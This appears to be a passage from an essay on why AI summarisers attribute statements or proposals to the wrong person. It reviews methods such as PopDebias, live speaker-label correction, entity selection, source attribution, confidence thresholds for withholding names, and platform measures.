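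Abdallah and colleagues developed PopDebias to reduce a model's preference for famous answers in multiple-choice questions. It multiplies the probability of each option by

*w*ᵢ = 1 − *b* × Popᵢ / Pop_max,

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Popᵢ is the option's fame, based on Wikipedia page views, Pop_max is the fame of the most famous option, and *b* sets the strength of the correction. To estimate *b*, the researchers trained a small model on about 10% of the questions, for which it had the right answers. A final step moves the probabilities closer together without changing which is highest.

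Suppose a model gives Holt a probability of 60% and Ruiz 40%, their fame scores are 1 and 0.1, and *b* is 0.5. The weights are 0.5 and 0.95, so Holt's probability drops to 44% and Ruiz's rises to 56%. PopDebias therefore corrects the attribution if Ruiz proposed the cut, but introduces an error if Holt did.

On the "popular trap" questions, where every wrong option is more famous than the right one, PopDebias raised the accuracy of eight models by an average of 27.6 percentage points. But always picking the least famous option would score 100% on these questions without any knowledge of the answers. Falcon-7B rose from 26.5%, about the level of guessing, to 76.2%, so most of its gain probably came from the design of the questions. Asking models to reason first or warning them about the bias raised accuracy by at most four points.

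PopDebias needs a fixed list of options, which a summariser doesn't have. A summariser writes a name in pieces, and the first piece of "Holt" could begin many other names, so it isn't yet clear whose fame to correct for. The summariser can also write "the mayor" or "she", or leave the person out. Ruiz may have no Wikipedia page from which to calculate a fame score, and many companies don't reveal the token probabilities that the method requires.

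A developer could have the model finish the summary, list everyone in the transcript who might have proposed the cut, and correct the probabilities for that list. This would still lower Holt's probability because she is famous, even when the transcript clearly names her. Abdallah and colleagues leave free text to future work.

### Correcting speaker labels during a meeting

If a transcript puts Ruiz's words under Holt's name, better summarising will not correct the error. A system by He and colleagues lets participants correct the labels while they talk. It shows a short summary after every ten segments of speech. A participant who sees an error can say, for example, "Hey Cobi, it wasn't Sara who mentioned overfitting; it was Rosa." A language model then finds the relevant words in the transcript and changes their label. If the corrected stretch lasts 5 to 20 seconds, the system also saves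 it as a new sample of Rosa's voice.

The researchers tested this on sixteen recorded meetings, with GPT-4o playing the participants who made corrections:

| Method | Speaking time under the wrong speaker |
|---|---|
| Live system without corrections | 22.1% |
| Mixed segments split | 17.3% |
| Mixed segments split, labels corrected | 17.7% |
| Mixed segments split, new voice samples added | 12.6% |
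| Mixed segments split, labels corrected and samples added | 10.4% |
| One extra voice sample from each participant at the start | 13.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the new voice samples, which help the system label later speech. Correcting labels alone did not reduce the total error. A team that doesn't want to interrupt its meetings could get much of the benefit by recording an extra sample from everyone at the start.

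Real participants may behave differently from GPT-4o. In a small trial, three of the researchers held conversations totalling 51 minutes and made 13 corrections, which took up 7.8% of the time. A simpler version of the system recognised only nine of the 13 as corrections. People may also be less likely to correct a misattributed joke by a colleague than a misattributed important decision, which would leave more errors overall but fewer important ones.

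Even a perfectly labelled transcript does not prevent the summariser from swapping names later.

### Selecting material before writing

In a long transcript, the sentence that identifies a speaker may be far from the discussion of her proposal. Software could first select the important quotations with their speaker labels, then have the model write each sentence of the summary from one of them. A line such as "Ruiz: I move that we cut the library budget" puts the name next to the proposal. Each quotation would need enough context to show whom its pronouns refer to.

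A simpler version selects only the people and things the summary should mention. In *GUMsley*, Lin and Zeldes (2024) gave GPT-4 three of these entities for each of 24 texts, including interviews and conversations. They scored each summary on whether it mentioned everything important and little else, with 1 as the best score. GPT-4 scored 0.50 without help, 0.59 with entities that people had chosen, and 0.49 with entities it had chosen itself in an earlier step.

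The human choices came from the reference summaries used for scoring, so they revealed part of the answer. The result suggests that selection helps only if the selector is better than the summariser, and it concerns missing names more than wrong ones. *NewsLensAI* (Maheshwari, Taploo and KhudaBukhsh) applies a related idea to news by giving the model names extracted from the article.

### Attaching a passage to each sentence

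After a model has written a summary, software can link each sentence to the source passage it is based on. The system in *Think Before You Attribute* (Batista, Vatai and Wahib, 2025) first predicts whether a sentence needs no passage, one passage or several. Its classifier uses 24 measurements, such as the sentence's length and the number of names in it. The system then searches for passages with a similar meaning.

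The classifier was right 95.7% of the time on a set of answers whose labels the researchers had corrected by hand, compared with about 84% for always predicting "one passage". On the original labels, it was right 70.6% of the time, no better than always predicting "one passage". Some of the difference between the classifier's two scores reflects real mistakes in the original labels. But the paper's examples of such mistakes are cases where the researchers agreed with the classifier, so the corrections may have favoured it.

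This step makes passages easier to find, but a passage with a similar meaning does not confirm that the name in the summary is correct. It would be more useful if software compared the passage's speaker with that name before publication, or if the summary displayed the passage without readers having to click.

### Leaving out an unclear name

When the source is unclear about who proposed the cut, a summary can say "a council member proposed it". This avoids naming the wrong person, but it denies the right person credit when the model's best guess would have been correct.

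Suppose a model makes 1,000 attributions. The source is clear in 900 of them, and the model gets 98% of those right. It gets 60% of the other 100 right.

| Policy | Right person credited | Wrong person credited | Nobody credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give a name | 942 | 58 | 0 |
| Withhold unclear names | 882 | 18 | 100 |

Withholding prevents 40 misattributions but removes 60 correct credits. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong name does. If crediting the wrong person is *c* times as bad as crediting the right person is good, and naming nobody counts as zero, the model should give a name only when its probability of being right is above

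*c* / (1 + *c*).

If giving a wrong name is as bad as omitting a correct one, the confidence threshold for naming someone is 50%. If a wrong name is three times as bad, the threshold is 75%. In an accusation of fraud, a wrong name might be 99 times as bad, which makes the threshold 99%. A single threshold for a whole product would be too strict for routine credit or too lax for accusations.

Some people may also lose more credits than others. Ruiz is more likely than Holt to have a name that the speech recogniser mishears, or to appear only once in a long transcript. A rule that withholds uncertain names would then omit Ruiz more often, even if it treated both women's names the same way. It could reduce wrong credits to Holt and still leave her the only person readers remember. Developers should therefore count right, wrong and missing credits separately, for both well-known and little-known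 people.

*Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (2021) gives some evidence of how removing unsupported names affects summary quality. Its model lists the names to include before writing a summary, and the researchers deleted those that the source did not support from the list. On CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, this hardly affected quality. On XSum, ROUGE-1 fell from 47.8 to 44.9, and a score for agreement with the names in the reference summaries fell from 55.5 to 43.2. Many XSum references contain names that are missing from the source, so part of the drop reflects the removal of unsupported names rather than worse summaries. However, some of the deleted names were probably correct.

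Withholding doubtful names also requires a reliable way to identify them. In Abdallah and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, models gave their chosen answers an average probability of 54% to 59%, whether the answers were obscure or famous. Yet they were right 45% of the time when they chose an obscure answer and only 3% when they chose a famous one. The design of the questions made most famous answers wrong, so the 3% does not apply to ordinary use, but the models' confidence still failed to warn of these errors. Low-quality audio, an unresolved pronoun or a disagreement between two records may be a better reason to withhold a name.

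Instead of guessing a name or omitting it, a summary can sometimes give the person's role, quote the ambiguous phrase, or include the note "speaker unclear" with a link to that moment in the recording. Participants could then add Ruiz's name, and readers would know that some credit is missing.

### Changes on platforms

Platforms can avoid some errors by showing the original title. If Ruiz has called her clip "Why I proposed the library cut", the platform doesn't need to replace that with "Mayor Holt Proposes Library Cut". The ACM Digital Library took a similar step when it went back to showing authors' abstracts before its AI summaries. However, the original text can be long, vague or wrong, and some clips have no title. In those cases, a platform could ask Ruiz to approve a suggested title before publishing it.

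If authors could edit generated text, or if it were open to other editors as Nelson proposed for ACM, people who know the work could correct errors. But authors could also remove fair criticism or take credit for a colleague's idea. The person misnamed is also not always the author. If Holt posts a video in which Ruiz proposes the cut, Ruiz needs a way to challenge the title too. An edit history would show who changed a name and why.

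Correcting the original page does not automatically correct the copies. To update them, a platform would have to record where each generated title came from and which search engines, apps and notifications used it. When someone corrected Holt's name to Ruiz, those services could then replace the old text or alert people who had seen it. This would work best between companies that exchange data directly, and would not reach a blogger who had retyped the title. No published test of such a system appears to exist.

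Switching summaries off for news prevents new errors of this kind but also removes the accurate summaries. Apple did this for several months in 2025, without publishing how many misattributions the suspension prevented or how much time readers lost. A narrower rule could switch off summaries only when an alert names someone in connection with a crime, a death or their private life, and show the publisher's wording instead. The Nadal alert would have met that condition, provided the software recognised the subject correctly.
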